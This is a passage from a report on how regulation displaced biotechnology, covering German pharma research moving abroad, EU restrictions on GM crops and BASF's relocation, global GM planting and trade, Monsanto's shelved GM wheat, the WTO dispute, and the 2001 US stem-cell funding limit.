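| Boehringer Mannheim | Weak | 49% | Higher |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Weak | 65% | Higher |

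Weber and colleagues conclude that the protests did the most damage in diversified companies, where few directors came from the drug business and biotechnology competed with chemicals. Their figures fit this, but chemical conglomerates may also have been worse at developing a new kind of drug even without protests. The make-up of the board perfectly separates the successful companies from the others, while the strength of local protest does not, because Schering succeeded in Berlin. Six companies are too few to settle the question, and executives looking back had a reason to blame activists for their own failures.

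Bayer and Hoechst held more biotechnology patents, adjusted for company size, than the other companies in the comparison, but they brought few products to market. A shortage of knowledge therefore does not explain the pattern.

Moving abroad created new problems. Bayer divided research, development, production and marketing among several American units, each responsible for its own profits and unused to working with the others. The main drug units of Bayer and Hoechst were unusually unlikely to cite patents from other parts of their companies, which suggests that knowledge was not passing between those parts. Weber told Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) that the companies had not anticipated these consequences. Research spending in Berkeley may therefore have produced less than the same spending would have in Germany, and the world probably lost some output even where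 a company replaced a German project with an American one.

### The attraction of the United States

American universities, investors and patents might have attracted these laboratories to the United States even if Germany had welcomed them. Leading German companies were already collaborating with American research centres such as Massachusetts General Hospital before the protests became serious. Germany had no venture capital for biotechnology, and start-ups began to appear there only after 1995. Silvia (1999), in *Reversal of Fortune*, a collection of papers on the German industry, adds that microelectronics had not become established in Germany the way biotechnology eventually did. Chip makers had no comparable fight over permits, so some of Germany's weakness in these industries must have had other causes.

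Gill considers over-regulation a superficial explanation. Observers had noticed since the early 1970s that German industry had little interest in modern biotechnology, and in 1995 many companies still doubted that they needed genetic engineering. He attributes this partly to the professional habits of chemists and plant breeders. The later behaviour of the big companies also suggests that the rules were only part of the problem. *Shareholder value, management culture and production regimes* examines Hoechst, Bayer and BASF from the mid-1990s, after parliament had loosened the Act, and predicts that they would eventually withdraw their drug research from Germany because American institutions suited it better.

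The two Boehringer companies are the best evidence that conditions in Germany also affected where companies put their research. Both could have gone to the United States for the same universities and patents, yet Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, describes Boehringer Mannheim as concentrating on Germany and Boehringer Ingelheim as keeping its research and production in Germany and Austria. Both faced weak protests and friendly state governments. They were also specialised drug companies, so the comparison with other firms is imperfect. But the attractions of Boston or California do not easily explain Hoechst's choice of France and Belgium or BASF's interest in Strasbourg.

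Conditions in the United States also explain the location of research better than that of manufacturing. A drug laboratory benefits from being near leading universities, but an insulin factory mainly needs permits, skilled workers and a reliable process. Hoechst had the skills and had nearly finished building the factory.

Academic research in Germany kept growing throughout the dispute. Between 1982 and 1987, the federal government and industry set up gene research centres in Heidelberg, Cologne, Munich and West Berlin (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, 2023). Shortly before the 1990 Act, Williams called the country one of the hardest places in the world to do molecular biology (*In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning*). Yet by Gill's count, the number of registered small-scale laboratories rose from 704 in 1987 to 1,254 in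 1990 and 1,929 in 1993. The number of larger facilities, working with more than ten litres, went from 60 to 53 and then 58. Changes in definition make the figures for larger facilities unreliable, but they suggest that the restrictions held back industrial use far more than basic research.

Silvia writes that the 1990 Act caused several chemical manufacturers to move research abroad and that thousands of biotechnology entrepreneurs left. The best-known corporate decisions to move date from 1988, so delays and uncertainty before the law explain them better than the law does. The figure of thousands probably includes many people who would have left anyway. Horst Domdey, a Munich biochemist who contributed to the same collection, had gone to California before 1984 because he could not learn molecular biology at home.

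BASF and Bayer probably built less in Germany because of the conflict over genetic engineering there, while American science influenced where the research went instead. Calculating a displacement ratio would require an estimate of what the companies would otherwise have built in Germany, and nobody has a good one. The restriction was very likely the main cause of the delay in manufacturing, but it may only have brought forward American research investments that the companies would have made within a few years.

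### Looser rules and a partial return

Germany's biotechnology industry grew quickly in the second half of the 1990s. Domdey reported that by mid-1998 it had 173 companies doing research and development, and the number of biotechnology firms was almost doubling each year. Many of the new firms later turned to developing drugs (Lange 2009).

Looser rules may have been necessary for the growth of Germany's biotechnology industry, which Silvia credits to deregulation, but they were clearly not enough to start it. The 1993 revision was fairly modest, and the surge in new companies came only in 1997, after public money had become available. A federal programme called BioRegio began to encourage start-ups after 1995, and companies could borrow two marks from public banks for every mark they raised from venture capitalists. Around 1994 Munich had two venture capital firms, each making about one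 biotechnology deal a year. By 1998 it had sixteen, and the seven that invested in biotechnology made up to ten deals a year.

Insulin manufacture recovered most completely. In 1998 Hoechst's drug business and the American company Pfizer announced a joint project on inhalable insulin. They built one of the world's largest insulin plants for it in Frankfurt. Hoechst's drug business then became part of Aventis through a merger with the French company Rhône-Poulenc. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Aventis received approval for another Frankfurt plant in December 2000, broke ground four months later and completed it in early 2003. The plant cost €150 million and made about 1,700 kilograms a year of insulin glargine, a modified insulin sold as Lantus.

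Permits no longer took years. In 2022 the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, the regional authority that had inspected Hoechst's plant in 1987, granted a permit for the Lantus plant less than eleven months after the application (*Genehmigung* (2022)). In 2024 Sanofi, the French company that now owns the site, announced that it would build another insulin plant there for €1.3 billion, to open by 2029. Hesse, whose government had once revoked Hoechst's permits, agreed to support the project together with the federal government, subject to European approval (GTAI's *Germany Attracts Another Billion-Euro Pharma Project* (2024)). About 4,000 of the 6,600 people at the site work directly or indirectly on insulin, according to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024).

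Frankfurt had kept its insulin business, so this growth was mostly a delayed expansion rather than a return from abroad. Ownership and control did move abroad, since Aventis had its headquarters in Strasbourg and Sanofi is French. According to Der Arzneimittelbrief, Sanofi has also stopped making ordinary human insulin, the product for which Hoechst designed its first plant.

The research that had moved to the United States did not come back in the same way. Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company to return its biotechnology research to Germany once the rules improved. Weber and colleagues explain that research and production staff learn from each other, which makes an established site hard to move. BASF later moved its crop research to the United States too, after a separate dispute. The new German firms added to the country's research but did not close the gap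 with the United States. In 1998 the United States had about 1,270 biotechnology companies and Germany had 173 by the same definition. The German companies were mostly younger, with less capital and fewer employees.

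## European limits on genetically modified crops and where the research went

Companies that developed genetically modified (GM) crops had no market for them in most of Europe, unlike German drug companies, which could sell genetically engineered medicines in Germany while they waited for permission to make them there. From the late 1990s the European Union approved very few GM crops for its farmers, and some governments banned even those. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its crop biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. A good part of its crop research stayed in Europe, although some reports said that all of it was leaving.

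### Approval, the halt and the opt-out

A GM crop is a plant whose genetic material scientists have altered in a laboratory, typically by inserting a gene from another species. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) puts the time from first research to sale at 8 to 12 years. Developers spend part of that time on field trials, small plantings in which they check that the new gene is stable and look for risks to health and the environment.

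A developer needs separate permissions to test a crop and to sell it. National authorities decide on field trials. For commercial growing, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the plant, and the European Commission decides after several rounds of consultation with the member states (Testbiotech, *Field trials of NGT plants*, 2026).

The EU authorised no new GM plants from October 1998 until 2004, though this halt was never a formal ban. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001.

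The EU still rarely approved GM crops for growing. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counted 100 EU approvals for animal feed and 99 for food up to 2018, but only three for growing, all maize. France banned growing any GM maize in 2014. In 2015, a new EU law let each member state restrict or ban GM crops on its own territory, and Germany and Italy were among those that opted out. In 2018, farmers grew GM maize on about 121,000 hectares, 95% of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had voluntarily stopped growing it.

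These rules in effect banned farmers from growing GM crops, while imports of GM feed continued. They also closed the market to companies selling GM seed, and moving a laboratory to America did not reopen it. A company could therefore be expected to drop crops meant for Europe, but it had no obvious legal reason to move its other research. BASF dropped some crops meant for Europe and also moved some of its other research.

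### BASF's move to North Carolina

On 16 January 2012 BASF announced that its subsidiary BASF Plant Science would concentrate on North and South America. The subsidiary would move its headquarters from Limburgerhof, in south-western Germany, to Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, and close two smaller sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden. BASF also stopped developing all products meant only for cultivation in Europe. These included the starch potato Amflora, two similar potatoes, potatoes resistant to late blight, and a wheat resistant to fungal disease.

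Reports of the job losses differed because they counted different things. PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012) gives the company's own figures:

| Jobs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 209 | Jobs leaving Limburgerhof (146 of 157), Gatersleben (57) and Svalöv (6) |
| 123 | Planned transfers from the two German sites to other Plant Science sites, mainly Raleigh |
| 78 | Planned cuts over two years |
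| 140 | Net reduction in Europe |

The transfers and cuts total 201, eight fewer than the jobs leaving the three sites. Eurofound (2012), an EU agency that tracks job losses, counted transferred jobs as lost and recorded "up to 200" cuts in Germany. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations* used the net figure of 140.

If all 78 cuts fell in Europe, then the other 62 of those 140 jobs went overseas and about 61 of the transferred jobs stayed in Europe. The displacement ratio, measured in jobs, would be 62 ÷ 140, or 44%. That assumes BASF would have changed nothing without the restrictions, which is doubtful.

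BASF was still studying fungal resistance in soybeans at Limburgerhof, Germany, in 2013, although Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012) had reported that it was ending all its GM plant development in Europe and moving it to the United States. The company had said it would strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, near universities it wanted to work with. *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reported that BASF's plant science president, Peter Eckes, denied the company was pulling out of Europe completely.

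The North Carolina site had housed some of BASF's plant science since 1998. Shortly before the headquarters arrived, BASF (2012) reported about 780 staff at the site and announced a $33 million expansion. When the new buildings opened, BASF counted about 950 people there. The transfers can't account for most of that growth. The site also did insecticide research and ran the company's North American pesticide business.

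BASF ended its potato projects rather than moving them abroad. It had spent 13 years seeking EU approval for Amflora, and opposition in Germany was so strong that its test sites needed constant guards. The company kept the applications for its other potatoes open for a year, then dropped them, citing uncertain regulation and threats to destroy its fields (BASF, 2013). It also ended an American project on more nutritious maize, cutting about 40 jobs.

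Larger cuts followed on both continents. BASF (2016) announced it would eliminate about 350 of its 700 jobs in plant biotechnology research, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It gave up projects it considered too technically difficult. So four years after its supposed departure, BASF still had at least 180 such jobs in Europe, and its American research had run into problems that had little to do with European law.

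### Other companies

There is less detail on other firms. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) states that large German companies, including Bayer, moved their research centres out of the EU because its market rejected GM crops. It gives no dates or job numbers, and BASF's case suggests that the statement is too sweeping. The paper is more specific about France, where the last GM field trial took place in 2013, although no law prohibited trials. French researchers and companies moved their trials to Britain and Argentina, among other places. This is a clear case of displacement, though of trials rather than whole laboratories.

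Other companies withdrew. The American seed company Pioneer applied to sell an insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant maize, and the EU's scientific committee supported the application in 2000, but Pioneer later abandoned it. Lheureux and Menrad found that small European firms had already scaled down their GM research by the early 2000s. They expected large companies to keep relocating and young scientists to leave for the United States. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt later estimated small losses of geneticists, which give that forecast only weak support.

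### Field trials

Field trials provide the best evidence beyond single firms, because the EU has kept a register of applications since 1991. GMWatch (2002), a group that campaigns against GM crops, reproduced yearly totals from Germany's Robert Koch Institute:

| Year | Applications for GM field trials in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 245 |
| 1997 | 250 |
| 1998 | 251 |
| 1999 | 248 |
| 2000 | 145 |
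| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002 | 49 |

Applications had risen from two in 1991 and stopped growing before the halt, but the 80% fall between 1999 and 2002 came straight after the ministers' agreement. The halt left companies with little reason to test crops they could not sell, although it did not prohibit trials. Large companies ran about 65% of the trials, so their decisions strongly affected the total.

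In the United States the number of trials was still rising. American developers had to file every year, while the average European application covered 2.6 years, so the totals are not directly comparable. Even allowing for this, Lheureux and Menrad found no decline in the United States as large as Europe's.

The contrast was sharpest for plants engineered to produce medicines. Developers applied for only 16 European field trials of them between 1991 and 2001, while American authorities issued 198 permits or acknowledgements by mid-2002. European scientists were doing early research on these plants, which were the subject of 11% of Europe's laboratory projects on GM crops, but they seldom tested them in the field.

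The restrictions did not cause every decline. Trials of plants with altered nutrients or industrial uses became less common from the mid-1990s in both Europe and the United States, probably because these products were hard to develop and sell.

When the EU introduced new labelling rules, researchers on a Commission study expected a surge in field trials, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. The recovery was modest, with applications passing 100 a year only in 2006 and 2009, according to Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors GM crops. Applications fell steadily from 2010, to about ten a year by 2014.

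The 2015 opt-out law came too late to have caused this second fall, unless companies anticipated it. Ichim mentions that activists destroyed trials, and years of waiting for approvals probably discouraged companies too. American figures for single crops show no matching collapse. *Recent Developments and Strategies for the Application of Agrobacterium-Mediated Transformation of Apple* counts 30 American applications for GM apple trials in 2001–2010 and 40 in the following decade. Apples are a small part of crop biotechnology, but the steady numbers are evidence against a general loss of interest.

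### Patents, papers and spending

The patent record matches the timing of the halt in approvals less closely. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, tracked plant biotechnology patents as a share of all patents. American and European growth began to diverge in 1995, three years before the approvals stopped. Since 1998, European filings in the field have grown more slowly than European patents in general, so the halt may have widened the gap. WIPO does not consider the cause settled.

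Vain (2006), in *Global trends in plant transgenic science and technology (1973–2003)*, found that publications on GM plants as a whole grew rapidly in Asia and steadily in North America, with a recent slowdown elsewhere, as one would expect if the restrictions had harmed European science. But papers on developing the technology itself stagnated or declined in both Western Europe and North America, according to ISAAA's *Upward Trend in Asian Publications on Transgenic Technology*, and European restrictions do not easily explain the North American trend.

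By 2003 Asia was publishing as many papers on plant genetic modification as either Western Europe or North America, as the journalist Wagdy Sawahel reported. China's public budget for farming research of all kinds also rose, from about $1 billion in 1990 to $9 billion in 2013, while the American budget was about $4 billion in both 1990 and 2015. Europe's share of the world's research would therefore have fallen even if European scientists had carried on as before.

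China now leads research on gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point. The European Commission's *Supporting innovation in the EU bioeconomy through intellectual property protection* examined about 1,250 studies of gene-edited crops published by April 2025. Researchers carried out 560 of them in China, 187 in the United States and 147 in the EU. Between August 2022 and April 2025, the number of plant traits under study rose by 62% in the EU and 87% elsewhere. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules, but these growth figures begin too late to show whether the ruling changed the trend.

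### Acceptance, mergers and American customers

When BASF abandoned its GM products for Europe in 2012, it said they made no business sense because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept GM crops. BASF had already spent years on these products, so its explanation is more believable than a threat to leave would have been.

The effect of the law is harder to separate from that of public opinion. Support for GM food in EU surveys fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010, though the EU gained members over that period. Even with faster approvals, many shops might have refused to stock GM food. This mattered less for the Amflora potato, whose starch was for industrial use, and Spanish farmers did buy GM maize seed where the law allowed it. The restrictions probably removed only a small market.

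Mergers also gave companies reasons to close laboratories. The ten largest seed companies had about 13% of the world market in 1985 and 61% by 2012, according to the European Commission. Rising research costs and the expense of patents and regulation encouraged firms to merge. Mergers could have reduced the number of companies running trials, but firms were merging in America too, where trials kept increasing. BASF's move in 2012 did not follow a takeover. When the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, an American pioneer of GM crops, in 2018, ownership moved to Europe even though research had moved the other way.

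American customers are a stronger alternative explanation for BASF's move. The United States seed market was worth roughly $18 billion in 2023, about 30% of the $60 billion world market, while the EPO, Europe's patent office, puts the European market at about €7 billion. BASF's main remaining projects, several of them shared with Monsanto, were for crops that American farmers grow on a large scale, such as maize, soybeans and cotton. It makes sense to run such a business near its customers, so BASF might well have moved the headquarters eventually even under looser European rules.

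The difference in rules accounts for part of the American market's size, however, because GM seed costs more and Europeans could hardly buy any. Demand from American customers also does not explain why BASF abandoned potatoes and wheat designed for Europe. The restrictions convincingly explain the cancelled European products and the collapse in field trials, but only partly explain the headquarters move.

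### Gene-edited plants in 2026

The EU has loosened its rules for some gene-edited plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the final vote on 17 June 2026. The European Commission explains that the regulation entered into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the old GM rules.

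The regulation creates two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities verify this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones. Plants with more complex changes go into the second category and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and GM labelling. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The same rules apply to imports, so developing plants abroad does not give a company easier access to the European market.

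Some field research had picked up before the reform. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe since 2016, including trials in Britain, which has loosened its rules since leaving the EU. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Search the database for deliberate release of GM plants* lists a 2024 trial of gene-edited maize by the American seed company Corteva, and maize trials in 2024 and 2025 by VIB, a Belgian research institute. Belgium had kept its crop research throughout the dispute, so the Belgian trials are better evidence of new activity than of laboratories coming back.

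Germany, which had no GM field trials after 2017, would be a better test. ResearchConnect's *EU Adopts New Framework for Plants Developed with Genomic Techniques* reports that Katja Becker, president of the German Research Foundation, expects trials to become much easier from mid-2028.

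## Genetically modified crops abroad, European imports and the spread of the restrictions

While companies gave up on GM crops for European fields, farmers on other continents kept planting more of them, and European livestock now eat part of the harvest. European buyers have also discouraged farmers from growing some GM crops in countries where doing so was legal.

### Planting worldwide and in Europe

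Commercial planting of genetically modified crops began in 1996. The consultancy AgbioInvestor tracks the area planted each year. Inf'OGM's *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* reproduces its figures up to 2024, and AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* gives the figure for 2025.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
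| GM crops worldwide (million hectares) | 186.9 | 186.4 | 189.1 | 196.2 | 202.2 | 202.9 | 209.8 | 216.0 |

Four crops (soya, maize, cotton and rapeseed) cover more than 99% of this land. A few countries account for most of it:

| GM area (million hectares) | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 47.0 | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Canada | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| India | 12.0 | 11.2 |
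| European Union | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Spanish farmers planted 69,400 hectares of GM maize in 2024 and Portuguese farmers planted 931, according to Donau Soja, ENGA and ProTerra's *Market Report* (2026), a publication of the non-GM industry. Their combined area was about 0.03% of the world's GM crop area, and about half of the 136,338 hectares reported for 2016 in Noisette's *Europe* (2022).

The law doesn't fully explain this decline, since Spain still allows the crop. The only GM maize that EU farmers may plant resists the corn borer, a caterpillar that is a serious pest in only some regions. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Guerrero (2025) calls the variety obsolete and notes that seed companies are losing interest in such a small market. More farmers might have stayed interested if the EU had approved newer varieties.

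Very little of the growth abroad can be displacement from Europe. If European farmers had planted GM varieties on all their maize, soya and rapeseed land, they would have added about 15 million hectares, or 7% of the world's GM area. If they had matched Spain, where a quarter of the maize is GM, they would have added about 2 million hectares. Brazil accounted for 91% of the world's growth between 2018 and 2024, and its expansion had other causes. Its farmers learned to fit in a maize crop after the soya harvest, ploughed up pasture and savanna, and sold most of their soya to China.

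### Soya for European livestock

The EU imports far more soya than it grows. For the 2025/26 season, the European Commission's *Oilseeds and Protein Crops market situation* (2026) estimates imports of 14.3 million tonnes of beans and 20.2 million tonnes of meal, the protein-rich feed left after mills press out the oil. EU farmers harvested 2.7 million tonnes of beans. About 90% of the imported soya is genetically modified, according to an American government estimate that Donau Soja, ENGA and ProTerra cite.

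The EU would have imported most of its soya even without the restrictions, so these imports can't be counted as production that the restrictions drove out of Europe. European mills get about 0.8 tonnes of meal from a tonne of beans, so the imported beans and meal together are equivalent to about 40 million tonnes of beans. Growing that much at European yields would take about 15 million hectares, more than EU farmers use for all their oilseeds. Better seed might still have persuaded some of them to plant more soya.

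Other imports contain less GM material. About 80% of the EU's imported maize is non-GM, because most of it comes from Ukraine, which has not approved GM maize for growing. Less than a quarter of imported rapeseed is GM.

### How European buyers influence foreign growers

EU law requires a label on food with GM ingredients but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label. Spanish feed mills have less reason to avoid GM maize, since practically all their feed already contains GM soya. Maize for human food sells at a better price, which has led Spanish farmers to plant more conventional varieties.

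The same demand affects what farmers outside Europe grow. Brazilian farmers grow a little under 2 million hectares of non-GM soya, mainly for European customers, compared with almost 46 million hectares of GM soya. Donau Soja's *New Multicrop Report* (2025) describes the Brazilian non-GM supply as historically low, which suggests that European influence is weakening. European buyers are also reluctant to accept sugar from GM cane. Brazil approved an insect-resistant cane in 2017, but farmers planted only 400 hectares of it the following year. The labels may not be the main reason for the small planting, since the insect that the cane was meant to control has developed strong resistance to the toxin in the plant.

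Differences in approval times cause a separate problem. American farmers can plant a new variety as soon as their own regulators allow it, which may be years before the EU does. Grain from many farms mixes in silos and ships, so a cargo can contain traces of a variety that is not yet legal in Europe, and European authorities can refuse the cargo. American maize exports to Spain collapsed from 1998 for this reason. Spanish traders turned to suppliers in other EU countries and in Brazil and Ukraine.

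American farmers kept planting GM maize because they had plenty of other customers. The European restrictions mostly changed who sold maize to whom. American exports to Europe later recovered as more American and European approvals coincided, though tariffs, the war in Ukraine and poor Brazilian harvests also affected the trade. By 2025 Guerrero expected American maize sales to Spain to exceed 2 million tonnes for the season.

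Small exporters can have more trouble. Canadian flaxseed must still be tested for a GM variety called Triffid before it enters the EU. Canada asked the EU in 2024 to end the tests, which Japan has already dropped, but the request was still unresolved in December 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *The Seventeenth Canada-EU Dialogue on Biotech Market Access Issues* (2026). European food companies had warned that they might change their terms of trade if the testing stopped, so private buyers may keep a rule in their contracts even after governments relax it.

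### The wheat that Monsanto shelved

In 1997 Monsanto began developing a wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, so that farmers could spray a whole field without harming the crop. On 10 May 2004 it postponed the project until wheat with other engineered traits was ready, which it expected to take four to eight years. It then withdrew its application to the US Department of Agriculture, according to a US Wheat Associates statement republished by Our World Is Not for Sale.

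Monsanto called this a business decision. Carl Casale, an executive at the company, pointed out that North America's spring wheat area had fallen by nearly 25% since 1997 (The Western Producer, *Monsanto shelves GM wheat*, 2004). The project was also small. India Environment Portal's *Rounded up* puts Monsanto's spending on wheat at about $5 million in 2003–04, less than 1% of its research budget. The company planned to put more effort into vegetable oils and crops that tolerate harsh conditions.

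The shrinking area is only a partial explanation. Monsanto had kept working on the wheat for years while the area fell, and even a smaller market could have been profitable if farmers had wanted the seed. Many did not, including American and Canadian farmers who already grew other GM crops. According to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Monsanto's share price hammered* (2004), they objected because buyers in Europe, Japan and some other countries had told them they would not take GM wheat.

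These farmers had a lot to lose. The EU and Japan together had bought around 45% of American wheat exports over the previous ten years, according to Times Higher Education's *The beginning of the end for genetically engineered crop technology?*. The Canadian Wheat Board, which marketed farmers' grain, reported that 87% of its buyers had asked for guarantees that their wheat was not GM, and it threatened to sue Monsanto. Because grain mixes easily, even farmers who never planted the new variety could have lost customers. Maize growers faced less risk because much of their crop became animal feed, whereas most wheat goes into food that would have needed a label in Europe.

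Fear of losing exports was therefore probably the main reason Monsanto dropped GM wheat in 2004, though the falling wheat area and the project's small budget made it easier to abandon. The role of European law is less certain. Japanese buyers also objected, and European millers might have refused GM wheat even if the EU had approved it quickly, because they expected their own customers to reject it.

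Production did not move to another country, because nobody was growing GM wheat commercially. Latin American regulators have since approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat, which *GM crops hit record highs* (Díaz Collins, 2026) includes in the region's recent expansion. Buyers' objections therefore delayed GM wheat but did not permanently prevent it.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

Three countries that exported GM crops also challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada requested consultations, the first stage of a formal dispute. Argentina brought a parallel complaint. The three countries objected to the general halt in approvals, delays to particular products, and bans by member states on products the EU had already approved.

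The panel published its report on 29 September 2006, and WTO members adopted it that November. Bodansky and Lester (2007), in *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, call it by far the longest panel report in the organisation's history. The panel agreed that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice. It found undue delay in 24 of 27 product applications, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. It also ruled against all nine national bans, which Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed, because none was based on a risk assessment that met the WTO's agreement on health and safety measures (WTO 2006).

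The ruling left the EU's approval system in place. The complainants had not challenged the law itself, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that a government could still ban a product if it had a proper risk assessment.

It is hard to credit the ruling with ending the halt, because the EU had already resumed approvals in 2004. The complaint may have sped up the resumption, but by then the EU also had the stricter rules that ministers had been waiting for. In December 2010, the EU counted 34 authorisations since the panel began work (WTO 2010). The United States replied that the EU had approved nothing since August and that delays were still a substantial barrier to trade. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still lists it as pending, and Canadian officials were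 still complaining about slow risk assessments in December 2025.

Nearly all the later approvals covered only food and feed, so they helped foreign farmers far more than companies that wanted to sell seed in Europe.

### Restrictions in Africa

According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency, the United States also told the WTO panel that the European halt had contributed to decisions by some poorer countries' governments to restrict trade in GM products and impede research on them. The EU answered that it was defending every WTO member's right to regulate. That was a reasonable legal defence, but it did not settle whether African governments had followed Europe's example.

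In *Starved for Science* (2008), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that Europe's restrictions had spread to Africa through European influence on its governments. In his account, European governments, which were large aid donors, and United Nations agencies supported the drafting of African biosafety laws that resembled Europe's. European campaign groups worked with African ones, exporters worried about losing European customers, and many African officials had close ties to Europe and shared its attitudes. Paarlberg thought this was bad for Africa, because its poor farmers needed higher yields much more than European farmers did.

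The best-known example is Zambia, which refused American maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002. One worry was that farmers would plant the grain and endanger exports to Europe. But the government also gave reasons unrelated to Europe. Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do because it is their main food, and the country had little capacity to test its safety.

Other governments have turned against GM crops after trying them. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton and abandoned it in 2016, after its cotton companies complained that the fibres were shorter and sold for less. Mexico has authorised no new GM cotton since 2019, and its GM area fell from 240,000 hectares in 2018 to about 10,000 in 2024. Mexico trades most with the United States, so fear of losing European customers is an unlikely explanation.

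Trade with Europe may better explain which crops African governments allowed. Several began with cotton, which needs no food label, and later allowed cowpeas and maize, which are mostly consumed locally. But these choices also make sense for countries with serious insect pests. Paarlberg's channels probably made restriction easier and more attractive, but there is no good estimate of how many governments would have allowed GM crops without them.

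### Approvals in Africa and Asia

South Africa has grown GM crops since the late 1990s and still has 94% of Africa's GM area, about 3.5 million of 3.7 million hectares in 2024. Sudan grows about 200,000 hectares of insect-resistant cotton. Since 2018, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Eswatini have also approved insect-resistant cotton, and Nigeria and Ghana have approved an insect-resistant cowpea. Ghanaian farmers first planted the cowpea in 2025, according to AgbioInvestor. Several African countries are also introducing GM maize. GM crops still cover very little land outside South Africa and Sudan.

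Asian governments have been more willing to approve GM cotton and animal feed than GM food. India grows about 11 million hectares of GM cotton. GM varieties cover almost half of Vietnam's maize land. China began commercial planting of GM maize and soya in 2023, and its total GM area grew by 79% in 2025. Food crops have had more setbacks. In April 2024, a Philippine court suspended approvals for an insect-resistant aubergine and for Golden Rice, which contains extra beta-carotene to prevent blindness. In Bangladesh, the area of GM aubergine fell by more than half after 2021 because the agriculture ministry lacked the money to supply seed.

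The European restrictions could both move production abroad and hold the technology back there, because they affected feed and food differently. European farmers had to compete without seeds that their foreign rivals used, which probably moved a little feed production to the Americas. Wheat growers abroad, however, were afraid of a GM variety that their own governments might have allowed, because of the European market. Wheat covers about as much of the world's land as all GM crops combined, so the effect on wheat could turn out to be larger, although Monsanto's variety was at first meant only for North American spring wheat.

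## The American limit on stem-cell funding, 2001 to 2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. American scientists could still do the work with other funding, but some feared that countries whose governments funded it more generously would take the lead. American research lagged for a few years, but private donors and state governments replaced much of the missing money, and by 2007 the country had largely caught up.

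### The cells and the policy

Most cells in the body do one job, such as forming skin or heart muscle. A stem cell can copy itself and turn into specialised cells. Adult stem cells normally produce only the cell types of their own tissue, but embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists hoped to use embryonic stem cells to study early development and eventually to grow replacement tissue.

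In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate stem cells from human embryos. They grew the cells into cell lines, populations that keep dividing in the laboratory and that researchers can share. Making a line destroys an embryo, and many opponents of abortion objected to it for that reason.

Congress had prohibited federal funding since 1995 for research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes how the rules then seemed about to loosen. Clinton administration lawyers decided that the prohibition did not cover research on cells that others had obtained without federal money. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, invited grant applications. The Bush administration put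 the applications on hold before NIH had funded any.

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. He placed no limit on private, state or local funds. His policy released the first federal grants for this research, so it was a restriction only compared with what scientists had come to expect.

The older lines were less useful than the government had suggested. NIH approved 78 of them, but only 21 proved good enough for research (Moon and Cho, 2014, *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*). Laboratories had grown most of the older lines on mouse cells, and the contamination made them unsuitable for treating patients. In 2005 NIH and other federal agencies spent about $550 million on all stem-cell research, but only about $24 million of that on human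 embryonic cells.

Scientists who held federal grants and wanted to study newer lines had to keep that research physically and organisationally separate from their federally funded work. This could mean raising private money for a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told Wilkie, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from his other work.

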